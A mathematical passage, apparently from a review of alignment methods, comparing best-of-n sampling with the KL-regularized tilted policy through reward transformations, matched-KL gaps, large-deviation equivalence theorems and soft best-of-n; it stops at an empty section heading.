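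Calibration can also prepare a model for best-of-n sampling after training. If users will see the best of four answers from the trained model, training should concentrate on the model's better answers. Balashankar and colleagues found that exp(10u) worked well as a reward here. Compared with the best existing method, it raised the win rate of best-of-4 sampling by up to 3% on a dialogue task and 8% on summarization. For an attacker who retries until the model produces something harmful, they used −exp(−10u), which emphasizes avoiding the worst answers.

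The log-sigmoid transformation of Wang and colleagues, the last row of the table, keeps some information about magnitude. They call an answer good if an annotator would prefer it to a chosen reference answer with reward r_good. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer with reward r is good with probability σ(r − r_good). With β = 1, tilting π_ref by the logarithm of this probability gives exactly π_ref conditioned on the answer being good.

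Well below the threshold, log σ(r − r_good) is nearly r − r_good, so the tilt is almost the same as with the raw reward. Above it, the transformed reward levels off towards zero. If two answers beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time and β = 1, tilting by the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second over the first by about 10, while tilting by the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. Since the transformed reward is never positive, Z is at most 1, and the tilted policy always exists.

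The threshold has to suit the prompt. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set it at an estimate of the 85th percentile of π_ref's rewards. Using zero for every prompt performed worse than the raw reward, as expected if the constant for each prompt is arbitrary. With suitable thresholds, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at every divergence they tested.

None of these transformations affects best-of-n when there is a single reward, apart from ties caused by estimating u from a finite sample. Soft best-of-n, which chooses among the draws with probabilities proportional to exp(β r), does depend on the scale. With several rewards, transforming each one before adding them can change which answer wins. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness,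 and their raw rewards have the same sum. After the log-sigmoid transformation, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good on both measures, if the two judgments are independent. That probability is 0.81 for the balanced answer and 0.45 for the other, so best-of-n picks the balanced one. In experiments with up to 191 draws, Wang and colleagues found that the transformed sum produced answers above π_ref's median on both measures more often than a weighted sum of the raw rewards did.

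## Measuring the gap at a given n

Best-of-n has one setting, n, and the tilted policy has another, β. Comparing best-of-4 with a tilted policy at an arbitrary β would mostly show which of them had moved further from π_ref. A fairer comparison matches their KL divergences first, in three steps for each prompt:

1. Calculate KL(π_bon‖π_ref) for the chosen n.
2. Find the β for which KL(π_β‖π_ref) has the same value.
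3. Compare the expected rewards of the two policies, and calculate KL(π_bon‖π_β), the divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy.

For step 1, the usual formula log n − (n−1)/n gives 0.636 nats for n = 4. When answers can repeat, the formula is only an upper bound. Beirami and colleagues prove that its error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the model's most likely answer. If δ is one in a million and n is 100, the error is at most 0.02 nats.

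For prompts with likelier answers, they propose an estimate that needs only ε, the probability under π_ref of the answer that best-of-n returned:

(1−ε)^n·[log n + (n−1)·log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)^n]·log([1 − (1−ε)^n]/ε).

This is close to log n − (n−1)/n when nε is small, and close to log(1/ε) when nε is large. Its average over returned answers was never below the true divergence in tens of thousands of random examples, but they have no proof that this always holds.

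Step 2 is a one-dimensional search, because KL(π_β‖π_ref) = β·E_β[r] − log Z rises steadily with β. (E_β and E_bon denote averages over answers from the tilted policy and from best-of-n.) With a real model, a large pool of S scored answers, each given probability 1/S, can stand in for π_ref. If no two scores are equal, best-of-n returns the answer with the i-th lowest score with probability (i/S)^n − ((i−1)/S)^n. We can get the tilted policy by reweighting the pool, as Aouad and colleagues did with 8,192 answers per prompt. Every divergence is then a sum over the pool.

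The pool must be much larger than n. If rewards follow a normal distribution under π_ref, the tilted policy that matches best-of-1,000 has a mean reward 3.4 standard deviations above that of π_ref. A pool of 8,192 answers contains only two or three with rewards above that level, too few for a reliable estimate.

### From a reward shortfall to a divergence

Steps 1 and 2 make the comparison in step 3 simple. By the gap formula from the first section, best-of-n falls short of the optimal value of J by KL(π_bon‖π_β)/β. Writing out both values of J and multiplying by β gives

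KL(π_bon‖π_β) = β·(E_β[r] − E_bon[r]) + [KL(π_bon‖π_ref) − KL(π_β‖π_ref)].

At matched KL, the bracket is zero:

**KL(π_bon‖π_β) = β·(E_β[r] − E_bon[r]).**

The divergence between the two policies is therefore β times the optimal policy's expected reward minus that of best-of-n, with the subtraction done first. The same identity holds for any other policy at matched KL, including a trained one.

Yang and colleagues state a related inequality as their Lemma 2. If a policy has a divergence of at most Δ from π_ref, and its expected reward is within ε of the optimum for that budget, then its divergence from the optimal policy π_β is at most βε. The inequality is strict when the policy does not use its whole budget, because the bracket in the full equation is then negative and the policy's divergence from π_β is less than β times its reward shortfall.

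A small reward shortfall does not guarantee a small divergence, because β can be large. One can judge the size of a divergence with Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the difference between the two policies' probabilities for any set of answers by √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.02 nats limits this difference to 10 percentage points, while 0.5 nats allows up to 50.

For a given β, the same gap formula shows that the n closest to π_β is the one that maximizes J. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the same for any restricted set of policies. With standard normal rewards and β = 1.128, the value at which π_β has the same KL as best-of-4, the divergence is 0.114 for n = 3, 0.111 for n = 4 and 0.134 for n = 5, so matching KL also gives the closest n in this case.

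### When the two policies are identical

Balasundaram and Rameshwar show that, for n ≥ 2 and rewards without ties, best-of-n equals a tilted policy, making the gap zero, if and only if the rewards of π_ref's answers are distributed as a maximum b minus an exponential variable. Most answers then score close to b, and lower scores become exponentially rarer.

The proof compares the weights the two policies give an answer. Let F(r) be the share of π_ref's answers that score at most r.

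1. If the policies are equal, then n·F(r)^(n−1) = exp(β r)/Z for every reward r that occurs.
2. Solving for F gives F(r) = exp(β(r − b)/(n−1)), where b = log(nZ)/β.
3. This function reaches 1 at r = b, so b is the highest reward. The rewards below b have no gaps, because F would be flat across a gap while the exponential keeps rising. They have no lower limit either, because F would fall to zero there while the exponential stays positive. The formula therefore holds for all r ≤ b.
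4. The probability that a reward falls more than t below b is then exp(−βt/(n−1)). This is an exponential distribution with mean (n−1)/β.
5. Conversely, suppose that the shortfall from b is exponential with mean θ. Then u = F(r) = exp((r − b)/θ), so r = b + θ·log u. This is the log-quantile reward up to scale and a constant, so best-of-n is the tilted policy with β = (n−1)/θ.

Step 5 also shows that if the policies coincide for one n, they coincide for every n. The mean shortfall θ depends on the reward distribution but not on n, so setting β = (n−1)/θ makes the policies match at each n. For example, the matching β is ten times as large for best-of-11 as for best-of-2.

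A transformation can make ordinary rewards meet the condition. For example, if r − r_good follows the standard logistic distribution, then u = σ(r − r_good) is uniform between 0 and 1, and the log-sigmoid reward is log u.

The gap is zero at every n when the grader only marks answers right or wrong, so that many answers tie. Best-of-n is then a tilted policy, because best-of-n and tilting both raise the odds of a right answer without changing the relative proportions among right answers or among wrong ones. For example, if a model is right 20% of the time, best-of-16 multiplies the odds of a right answer by 138, which is a tilt with β = log 138 ≈ 4.9.

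Real models choose among separate answers, so the continuous condition can hold only approximately. Balasundaram and Rameshwar measure the error in a simple case. They take d equally likely outcomes, y = 1/d, 2/d, …, 1, and keep the log-quantile reward, log y up to scale and a constant. Best-of-n returns the i-th outcome with probability (i^n − (i−1)^n)/d^n, while the tilted policy returns it with probability proportional to i^(n−1). For n ≥ 4, the divergence between them is

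KL(π_bon‖π_β) = n/(8(n−2)d²) + terms of order 1/d³.

With n = 10 and d = 100, this is about 0.00002 nats. The tilted policy in this result has a slightly smaller divergence from π_ref than best-of-n does, and matching the two divergences makes the gap even smaller. A model with many unlikely answers can therefore have a large gap only if its rewards are distributed differently.

### How the gap depends on the rewards

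The table compares four reward distributions at n = 4, with β set so that both policies have a divergence of 0.636 nats from π_ref. It assumes no ties. The exponential distributions have mean 1, and the normal distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Rewards under π_ref | β | Expected reward, tilted | Expected reward, best-of-4 | Standard deviation, tilted | Standard deviation, best-of-4 | KL(π_bon‖π_β) |
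|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero minus an exponential | 3.00 | −0.250 | −0.250 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 4.92 | 0.804 | 0.800 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Normal | 1.13 | 1.128 | 1.029 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Exponential, long upper tail | 0.61 | 2.587 | 2.083 | 2.59 | 1.19 | 0.31 |

For uniform rewards, an answer's reward is its quantile, so the expected reward is the win rate against π_ref. Gui and colleagues calculate that best-of-n's win rate, n/(n+1), is always less than one percentage point below the optimum, and that the gap is largest at n = 2.

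The last column grows with the difference in spread. In every row except the first, rewards are less spread out under best-of-4 than under the tilted policy. This is because the log of the tilted weight is linear in reward, with slope β, while the log of the best-of-n weight is log n + (n−1)·log F(r), which is linear only if log F is. For normal rewards, log F flattens towards the top, and is almost the same at the 99.9th percentile as at the 99th. Best-of-n therefore gives less weight than the tilted policy to the very best answers. It also gives less to poor answers, where log F is steep, so more of its probability falls in between.

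Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, point out that with n = 64, about half of the answers that best-of-n selects come from the top 1%. With normal rewards, the tilted policy at matched KL returns such an answer 58% of the time, which looks similar. A finer division shows how different the two policies are:

| Quantile of the returned answer | Best-of-64 | Tilted, normal rewards |
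|---|---|---|
| Below 0.95 | 4% | 19% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 49% | 23% |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 41% | 29% |
| Above 0.999 | 6% | 28% |

The tilted policy returns far more exceptional answers than best-of-n does, and also far more ordinary ones. The exceptional answers more than make up for the ordinary ones, so its expected reward is higher.

If very low rewards are more common than an exponential distribution allows, log F can bend the other way, making best-of-n more spread out than the optimal policy instead of more bunched. To check how close the two policies are, a developer can score a few thousand answers to a prompt and plot the log of each answer's quantile against its reward. The policies are close if the plot is nearly straight over the range that best-of-n selects from.

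### Why the gap can grow with n

One might expect more draws to bring best-of-n closer to the tilted policy. For normal rewards, the opposite happens:

| n | Matched KL | Expected reward, tilted | Expected reward, best-of-n | Reward shortfall | KL(π_bon‖π_β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.636 | 1.128 | 1.029 | 8.8% | 0.11 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 2.689 | 2.508 | 6.7% | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 3.438 | 3.241 | 5.7% | 0.67 |

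Tilting a standard normal distribution moves its mean to β and leaves its standard deviation at 1, with a KL divergence of β²/2 nats from the original. The tilted policy's expected reward at matched KL is therefore β. Aouad and colleagues use the corresponding upper limit in their theory. A policy with divergence K can raise the mean of a normally distributed reward with standard deviation σ by at most σ√(2K), and the tilted policy reaches this limit.

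Best-of-n falls short because some of its divergence comes from narrowing the distribution, which doesn't raise the expected reward. Best-of-4 has an expected reward of 1.029 and a divergence of 0.636 nats. A tilted policy reaches the same expected reward with the minimum divergence, 1.029²/2 = 0.530 nats, so the excess for best-of-4 is 0.106 nats. For best-of-1,000, the excess is 0.66 nats, and the standard deviation of the rewards is only about 0.35, compared with 1 for the tilted policy.

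As n grows, the shortfall shrinks as a percentage of the tilted policy's reward, but the divergence between the policies grows without limit, at about the rate of ½ log log n. A plot of reward against KL can therefore make best-of-n look increasingly close to optimal even as the policies move further apart. This growth is compatible with the limit theorems for long answers, which concern the divergence divided by the length of the answer.

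The direction of the divergence also matters. KL(π_bon‖π_β) averages over answers from best-of-n, so answers that the tilted policy returns but best-of-n rarely does have little effect on it. The reverse divergence, KL(π_β‖π_bon), is about 0.18 nats at n = 4 and 2.2 at n = 100. The tilted policy that matches best-of-100 returns an answer from outside the top 10% about 8% of the time, while best-of-100 does so about once in 38,000 attempts.

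For uniform rewards, the gap falls to about 0.002 nats at n = 16, because log F is almost linear near the maximum reward and both policies concentrate there as n grows. The gap also shrinks for other rewards with a hard upper limit, as long as their density at that limit is positive and finite. So whether a larger n narrows the gap depends on the upper end of the reward distribution.

### Numerical experiments

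Two published experiments appear to disagree about how close the policies are. Yang and colleagues generated random reference distributions and used log q(y) as the reward, where q is a second random distribution. With more than 1,000 possible outcomes, KL(π_bon‖π_β) never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n from 1 to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* plots expected reward against KL for the three-answer example in the previous section. Best-of-n stays clearly below the optimal curve until n is about 50. The paper concludes that, for a fixed n, best-of-n is not guaranteed in general to approximate the tilted policy.

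The matched-KL identity puts both results on the same scale. In the three-answer example, the gap is:

| n | 2 | 4 | 8 | 10 to 12 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π_bon‖π_β) | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.06 |

The peak of 0.52 is slightly above the 0.5 that Yang and colleagues report for small sets of outcomes. The two results are consistent because the 0.5 comes from the random cases they tried and is not a proven bound. An example chosen to show a large gap can easily have a slightly larger gap than random cases do.

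The gap closes by n = 50 because both policies then return the best answer most of the time. That answer has a probability of 5% under π_ref, so best-of-50 returns it 92% of the time, and the tilted policy with the same KL returns it 94% of the time. With a finite set of answers and a single best one, both policies almost always return the best answer once n is large enough. For a language model writing long text, the best possible answer is so unlikely that no practical n comes close to this point.

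The small-n gap depends on the reward values as well as the number of outcomes. Beirami and colleagues use another three-outcome example, in which the outcomes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the reference policy and the rewards are their quantiles with ties counted as half (0.3, 0.75 and 0.95). Best-of-4 returns the outcomes with probabilities 0.13, 0.53 and 0.34, and the tilted policy at matched KL returns them with probabilities 0.14, 0.48 and 0.38. The gap is only 0.004 nats, about one-sixtieth of the gap at n = 4 in the other example. In that example, the best answer's reward is far above the other two, and the size of this difference affects the tilted policy but not best-of-n.

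Many outcomes alone do not make the gap small either. A model with millions of equally likely answers and normally distributed rewards would have a gap of about 0.67 nats at n = 1,000. The much smaller gaps that Yang and colleagues found must therefore be partly due to the rewards they generated. They do not specify how they drew their random distributions. One common method is to draw a uniform random number for each outcome and divide by the total. The reward log q(y) would then be a constant minus an exponential variable, which is the distribution for which the gap vanishes when there are many outcomes. If they used this method, their result confirms the equality condition but does not show how best-of-n behaves with a learned reward model, whose scores may be distributed differently.

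## What the long-output equivalence theorems prove

Two papers prove that the divergence per token between best-of-n and the tilted policy goes to zero as answers get longer and n grows with their length, even though best-of-n can move further from that policy with larger n.

### The two theorems

Yang and colleagues study a simplified language model that writes answers of exactly m tokens. It draws each token independently from one fixed distribution p. Each token has its own reward, and the reward of an answer is the sum over its tokens. Let δ be the KL budget per token, so that the whole answer has a budget of mδ, and let π_β be the tilted policy that uses all of it. Under some technical conditions, if n = exp(mδ), then

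(1/m)·KL(π_bon‖π_β) → 0 as m → ∞.

This choice of n gives both policies the same limit on their divergence from π_ref, since KL(π_bon‖π_ref) is at most log n = mδ.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar later proved the same limit for models in which the next token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens. Those preceding tokens form the state of a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The chain must be able to get from any state to any other, must not be locked into a fixed cycle, and must start from its long-run distribution. The reward is a sum over pairs of adjacent states, so it can penalize repeating a word, for example.

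### Large deviations

The proof has to establish how good the best of exp(mδ) answers is. In a long answer, the average reward per token is almost always close to its mean. Large-deviation theory describes the exceptions. For any s above the mean,

P(average reward ≥ s) ≈ exp(−m·I(s)),

where I is called the rate function. The sign ≈ means only that the exponents per token agree in the limit, so factors such as √m are ignored.

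If each token is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, then I(0.6) = 0.0201 for an average of at least 0.6. The true probability of such an average is 0.028 for 100 tokens and 1.4 × 10^−10 for 1,000, which correspond to exponents of 0.0356 and 0.0227 per token. These exponents approach 0.0201 slowly because of the ignored factors.

For independent tokens, the rate function is I(s) = βs − Λ(β). Here Λ(β) is the logarithm of the average of exp(β r) for a single token, and β is the tilt that raises the mean reward per token to s. Two bounds establish this:

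1. An answer with an average reward of at least s has exp(β r) ≥ exp(βms). The average of exp(β r) over π_ref is exp(mΛ(β)), so the share of such answers is at most exp(−m(βs − Λ(β))).
2. Under the tilted policy with mean s, averages close to s are typical. Tilting multiplied the probability of each of these answers by about exp(m(βs − Λ(β))). Dividing by this factor shows that π_ref produces them with a total probability of about exp(−m(βs − Λ(β))).

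The exponent βs − Λ(β) is also the tilted policy's KL divergence from π_ref per token. I(s) therefore measures both how rare an average reward of s is under π_ref, which best-of-n depends on, and how much divergence a policy needs to make s its mean reward, which tilting depends on.

### One proof for both theorems

Inserting the formula for π_β into the divergence gives three terms:

KL(π_bon‖π_β) = KL(π_bon‖π_ref) − β·E_bon[r] + log Z.

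Divide each by m and let m grow:

1. The first term is at most log n, or δ per token.
2. Among exp(mδ) answers, the expected number with an average reward of at least s is about exp(m(δ − I(s))). If I(s) is above δ, this number goes to zero. If it is below δ, the number grows exponentially, and at least one such answer is almost certain to appear. The best answer's average reward therefore converges to the value s_δ at which I(s_δ) = δ. The second term becomes −βs_δ.
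3. For independent tokens, log Z is exactly mΛ(β), so the third term is Λ(β).

The tilted policy uses δ nats per token, so its mean reward s satisfies βs − Λ(β) = δ. This is the condition I(s) = δ, so s = s_δ. The three terms then sum to δ − βs_δ + Λ(β) = 0. Since the first term was an upper bound and a KL divergence cannot be negative, the limit is zero.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar take this route. When the reference policy is a Markov chain, only Λ changes. They multiply each transition probability by exp(β × the transition's reward), and Λ(β) is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix. The tilted policy is also a Markov chain, but its transition probabilities vary with position because the value of entering a state depends on the rewards that can still follow. In a long answer, these probabilities are almost constant except near the end. Yang and colleagues instead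 show that the token frequencies in the best answer converge to those of the tilted policy, then use their lemma that a policy with nearly optimal reward must be close to π_β.

### An example with three tokens

Yang and colleagues illustrate their theorem with three tokens, with probabilities p = (1/5, 3/10, 1/2) and rewards log(2/3), log(1/9) and log(2/9). They take m = 10 and δ = 0.11, so n = exp(1.1), or about 3. They plot average token frequencies and find best-of-3 "remarkably close" to the tilted policy.

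The numbers are less impressive:

| Policy | Frequency of token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Gain in total reward over π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best-of-3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 1.68 |
| Tilted, δ = 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 3.02 |

Best-of-3 achieves only about 56% of the tilted policy's gain, mainly because its KL divergence from π_ref is much smaller (log 3 − 2/3 = 0.43 nats, compared with 1.1 nats). Setting n = exp(mδ) matches the two divergences only in the limit. If the tilted policy's divergence is also set to 0.43 nats, it gains 1.87, and best-of-3 achieves 90% of that.

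### The divergence itself does not vanish

Yang and colleagues describe KL(π_bon‖π_β) as "vanishingly small" in their introduction, but their theorem proves this only for the divergence per token. The total divergence grows roughly as ½ log m.

The cause is the difference in spread described in the previous section. Under the tilted policy, the total reward is a sum of m independent terms, so its standard deviation grows like √m. Under best-of-n, the selected answer's reward has a standard deviation of about 1.3/β for any m, because near the top of the n draws, the expected number of answers above a given reward falls by a factor of e for every additional 1/β of reward.

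The growth of the divergence comes from the factors that large-deviation theory ignores. The probability that a single draw reaches a total reward of m·s_δ is smaller than exp(−mδ) by a factor proportional to √m. The best of exp(mδ) draws therefore falls short of m·s_δ by about (½ log m)/β. Multiplying this shortfall by β gives the ½ log m. With the constants included,

KL(π_bon‖π_β) ≈ ½·log(2πmβ²σ²) − 1.58,

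where σ² is the variance of one token's reward under the tilted policy. (This assumes that the possible total rewards are not evenly spaced.) For the three-token example with δ = 0.11, the formula gives:

| m | n | Standard deviation of total reward, tilted | Standard deviation, best-of-n | KL(π_bon‖π_β) | KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60,000 | 6.7 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10^47 | 21 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.002 |
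| 10,000 | 5 × 10^477 | 67 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 0.0003 |

The last two columns move in opposite directions. At m = 10,000, only about 4% of the tilted policy's answers have total rewards within a range that contains 95% of best-of-n's. As m grows further, you can almost always tell from a single answer's total reward which policy produced it.

In practice, n stays fixed while answers get longer. The total reward then becomes approximately normal, by the central limit theorem, and the gap at matched KL approaches its value for normal rewards, which is 0.49 nats at n = 100. Longer answers do not reduce it further. The theorems also don't help choose n precisely, because multiplying n by 1,000 adds only 6.9 nats to log n, and this difference becomes negligible when divided by a large answer length m.

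The theorems show that short passages become distributed alike under the two policies as answers get longer. Yang and colleagues prove that in their model, reordering an answer's tokens does not change its probability under best-of-n. The tokens are still not independent. With two tokens and n = 2, the best token fills both positions with probability 0.078, compared with 0.112 if the positions were independent. But because order does not matter and the tilted policy's tokens are independent, the divergence for any stretch of k tokens is at most k/m of the divergence for the full m-token answer (if k divides m). In the example with m = 1,000, this is about 0.02 nats for a 10-token passage. By Pinsker's inequality, the two policies' probabilities for any set of such passages then differ by at most about 10 percentage points, and this bound shrinks as m grows.

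### A conjecture about rare outcomes

Yang and colleagues also conjecture that the two policies agree on atypical answers, in the sense that best-of-n satisfies a large-deviation principle with the same rate function as the tilted policy. The conjecture is false as worded.

Consider the chance of an average reward below s, for some s less than s_δ. Under the tilted policy, this chance shrinks exponentially in m. Best-of-n returns such an answer only if all n draws fall below s. Each draw exceeds s with probability of about exp(−m·I(s)), so the chance that none does is about

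exp(−n·exp(−m·I(s))) = exp(−exp(m(δ − I(s)))).

Since I(s) is below δ, this is an exponential of an exponential. In the three-token example with m = 100, the tilted policy scores no better than π_ref's mean about three times in a million. Best-of-n does so only if all 60,000 draws fall below the mean, which has a probability of roughly 10^−18,000.

The upper tails differ as well. For s above s_δ, best-of-n reaches s with probability about exp(−m(I(s) − δ)), which is n times the probability for a single draw. The tilted policy's decay exponent per token is smaller by β(s − s_δ), so exceptionally good answers are exponentially more common under it than under best-of-n. The correct rate function for best-of-n is I(s) − δ above s_δ and infinite below it.

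Both tail bounds appear in the proof by Balasundaram and Rameshwar, who do not discuss the conjecture. The original proof by Yang and colleagues also contains a doubly exponential bound. The theorems still hold because they depend only on where the average reward concentrates, which is s_δ for both policies.

### The cost of n = exp(mδ)

In the three-token example, a modest budget of δ = 0.05 nats per token raises the mean reward per token by about a third of a standard deviation. But it requires exp(10), or about 22,000, samples for a 200-token answer and exp(20), or about 485 million, for a 400-token answer.

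*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves a similar limit for answers made of m independent tokens, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Best-of-n needs on the order of exp(2mε²) samples to raise the average reward per token by ε. For ε = 0.1, this is about 55 samples at m = 200 and 485 million at m = 1,000. Longer answers require more samples because their average rewards vary less from one answer to another.

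Soft best-of-n, which picks a sample at random with weights proportional to exp(βr), does not avoid this problem. The paper's error bound depends on the variance of exp(βr) divided by its squared mean. For m independent tokens, this ratio is a^m − 1, where a is the mean of exp(2βr) for one token divided by the square of the mean of exp(βr). The paper gives (a − 1)^m instead, which would shrink with length whenever a is below 2. With the correct formula, the number of samples the bound requires grows exponentially with length for any β > 0.

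### Choosing token by token or block by block

In the additive model, a sampler can produce the tilted policy with much less computation by selecting at each token instead of after the whole answer is generated. Because the reward is a sum and the tokens are independent, tilting each token's distribution separately with the same β gives exactly the tilted policy for whole answers.

In the earlier example, each token is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability. With m = 1,000 tokens, drawing two candidates for each token and keeping the better one makes 75% of the tokens worth 1 and requires generating 2,000 tokens. Best-of-n would need more than 10^56 whole answers to reach 75%. Tokenwise selection also gives an exact tilted policy here because the reward has only two values.

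With more than two reward values, tokenwise selection diverges from the tilted policy at every token, and the divergence adds up. In the three-token example, choosing the better of two candidates for each token gives 89% of the reward gain that tilting gives at the same KL. The divergence is 0.034 nats per token, or 3.4 nats for 100 tokens. Because the divergence per token does not shrink as m grows, tokenwise selection is not equivalent to tilting in the sense of the theorems. Best-of-n on whole answers is equivalent in that sense, but at m = 100 it would need about 6 million answers to use the same KL.

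In blockwise best-of-n, which Mudgal and colleagues proposed, the model draws n continuations of B tokens, keeps the one with the highest score, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues prove that the method's KL divergence from π_ref is at most the expected number of blocks times (log n − (n−1)/n).

The table compares the three methods for answers of 200 independent tokens with normally distributed rewards. Expected rewards are in standard deviations of an ordinary answer's total reward.

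| Selection | Tokens generated | KL from π_ref | Expected reward | Optimum at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers, n = 22,026 | 4.4 million | 9.0 | 4.04 | 4.24 |
| 10 blocks of 20 tokens, n = 6 | 1,200 | 9.6 | 4.01 | 4.38 |
| Single tokens, n = 2 | 400 | 38.6 | 7.98 | 8.79 |

Blockwise selection achieves almost the same reward as selection among whole answers while generating less than a thousandth as much text, with only a small loss of efficiency. Tokenwise selection generates even less text but is hard to control, since even n = 2 produces more than four times the divergence.

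The savings depend on being able to score unfinished answers. This is easy in the additive model, because the tokens already written have a known reward and do not affect later ones. For a real model, someone has to train a separate network to do the scoring, as Mudgal and colleagues did. The scorer also has to run at every step, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* says can take too much computation when selection happens token by token. According to Beirami and colleagues, blockwise selection generally reaches similar tradeoffs between reward and KL with an n about ten times smaller. That reduction is useful, but much smaller than the factor of several thousand in the table.

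### How far real models are from the assumptions

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not reflect real-world use, and *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* says the same about its additive model.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar allow memory, which brings the theory closer to real language models, but less than it seems. A model that conditions on the last 1,000 tokens is a Markov chain, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 it has about 10^4,699 states. The theorem describes answers long enough for the chain to settle into its long-run behaviour. An answer shorter than the context window never reaches that behaviour, because each state contains everything written so far and no state occurs twice. Real answers also stop at an end marker, while the theorem assumes a fixed length and a chain that can always leave its current state.

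The additive reward is a stronger assumption, and the conclusion can fail after a change to the reward that preserves the ranking of answers. Suppose an answer has m tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the reward is the number of ones, the theorem applies. Suppose instead that the reward is m for an answer of all ones and the fraction of ones for any other answer. The ranking is the same, so best-of-n does not change. Set n = 2^(m/2), which gives a per-token budget of δ = ½ log 2, or about 0.35 nats. Best-of-n then returns answers with about 89% ones, and its expected reward is about 0.9. With the same budget, the tilted policy for the new reward returns the all-ones answer about half the time and a nearly ordinary answer otherwise, so its expected reward is about m/2. The divergence per token between the two policies approaches 0.35 nats instead of zero.

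A reward model that gives a finished answer a single score need not be additive. The spread of its scores need not grow in proportion to √m as answers get longer, and a single wrong step near the end of a proof can determine the score. The theorems give no estimate of the gap for such a reward at any length, so a developer has to measure it from the distribution of scores at the n in use.

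## Soft best-of-n: choosing among the samples at random

Best-of-n always returns the top-scoring answer, so drawing more answers does not turn it into the tilted policy. Soft best-of-n changes only this last step, choosing among the n answers at random and weighting each by the same exponential factor of its reward that the tilted policy uses. For a fixed β, its output distribution approaches the tilted policy π_β as n grows.

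### The algorithm and its output distribution

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* defines the procedure as follows:

1. Draw n answers y₁, …, yₙ independently from π_ref.
2. Score each answer with the reward r.
3. Return answer yᵢ with probability exp(β r(x, yᵢ)) divided by the sum of exp(β r(x, yⱼ)) over all n answers.

For example, with β = 1 and three draws with rewards 0, 1 and 2, the selection probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. Statisticians have long used the same procedure, called sampling-importance resampling, which *NEO* (2021), a paper on Monte Carlo methods, credits to Rubin (1987).

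The probability of returning a given answer y follows from symmetry. Each of the n positions is equally likely to supply the returned answer, so it is enough to find the probability that the first draw is y and wins, and multiply by n. This gives

π_soft(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(β r(x, y))·E[1/A],

where A is the average of exp(β r) over y and n − 1 fresh draws from π_ref. The tilted policy has the same formula with 1/Z in place of E[1/A]. Soft best-of-n therefore replaces the normalizing constant that nobody can compute with an average over a small sample.

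The limits follow from the formula and the procedure:

- As β goes to 0, every draw becomes equally likely to win, and the output distribution becomes π_ref.
- As β grows with n fixed, the top-scoring draw almost always wins, and the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n.
- As n grows with β fixed, A converges to Z, and the output distribution becomes π_β.

The earlier example with three answers, whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, shows the last limit at work. Here β = 2.976.

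| Draws | Probabilities of A, B and C | KL(π_β‖π_soft) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (π_ref) | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.425 |
| 4 | 0.63, 0.23, 0.14 | 0.122 |
| 16 | 0.53, 0.21, 0.26 | 0.015 |
| 64 | 0.48, 0.20, 0.32 | 0.001 |
| No limit (π_β) | 0.47, 0.19, 0.34 | 0 |

With four draws, no value of β can bring C up to 0.34, because C appears among the draws only 18.5% of the time.

### Adding noise and taking the maximum

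*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes an equivalent way to make the random choice, which is to add independent standard Gumbel noise Gᵢ to each β r(x, yᵢ) and return the answer with the highest total. A standard Gumbel variable is minus the logarithm of an exponential variable with mean 1. The total for answer i is therefore minus the logarithm of an exponential waiting time with rate exp(β r(x, yᵢ)), so the answer with the highest total is the one with the shortest waiting time. The probability that a given waiting time is the shortest is its rate divided by the sum of the rates, which is the selection probability in step 3.

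Dividing the totals by β shows that soft best-of-n is ordinary best-of-n with the noisy reward r + G/β. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, so if two answers' rewards differ by much less than this, each is about equally likely to beat the other.

This noise also makes soft best-of-n depend on the differences between rewards, not only on their ranking. Suppose β = 1 and two samples have rewards 1 and 2. The better sample is chosen 73% of the time. Doubling both rewards raises this to 88%, and replacing each reward by its exponential raises it to 99%. The selection probabilities stay the same only under changes to the reward that also leave the tilted policy unchanged.

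*Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling* (Kobayashi, 2026) uses soft best-of-n to choose the actions of simulated robots. The scale of the scores varies with the robot's situation, so no single β suits every situation. The method therefore first divides each score by the average score of the n candidates. Multiplying all the scores by a factor then has no effect, but adding a constant to them now changes the gaps between them. For example, scores of 1 and 2 end up 0.67 apart, while scores of 11 and 12 end up 0.09 apart.

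A developer who trusts only the ranking can use the log-quantile reward, log u, in step 3. The target is then the policy with weights proportional to u^β, which is best-of-(β+1) if there are no ties. With β = 1.5, the procedure approximates best-of-2.5.

### A bound on the distance from the tilted policy

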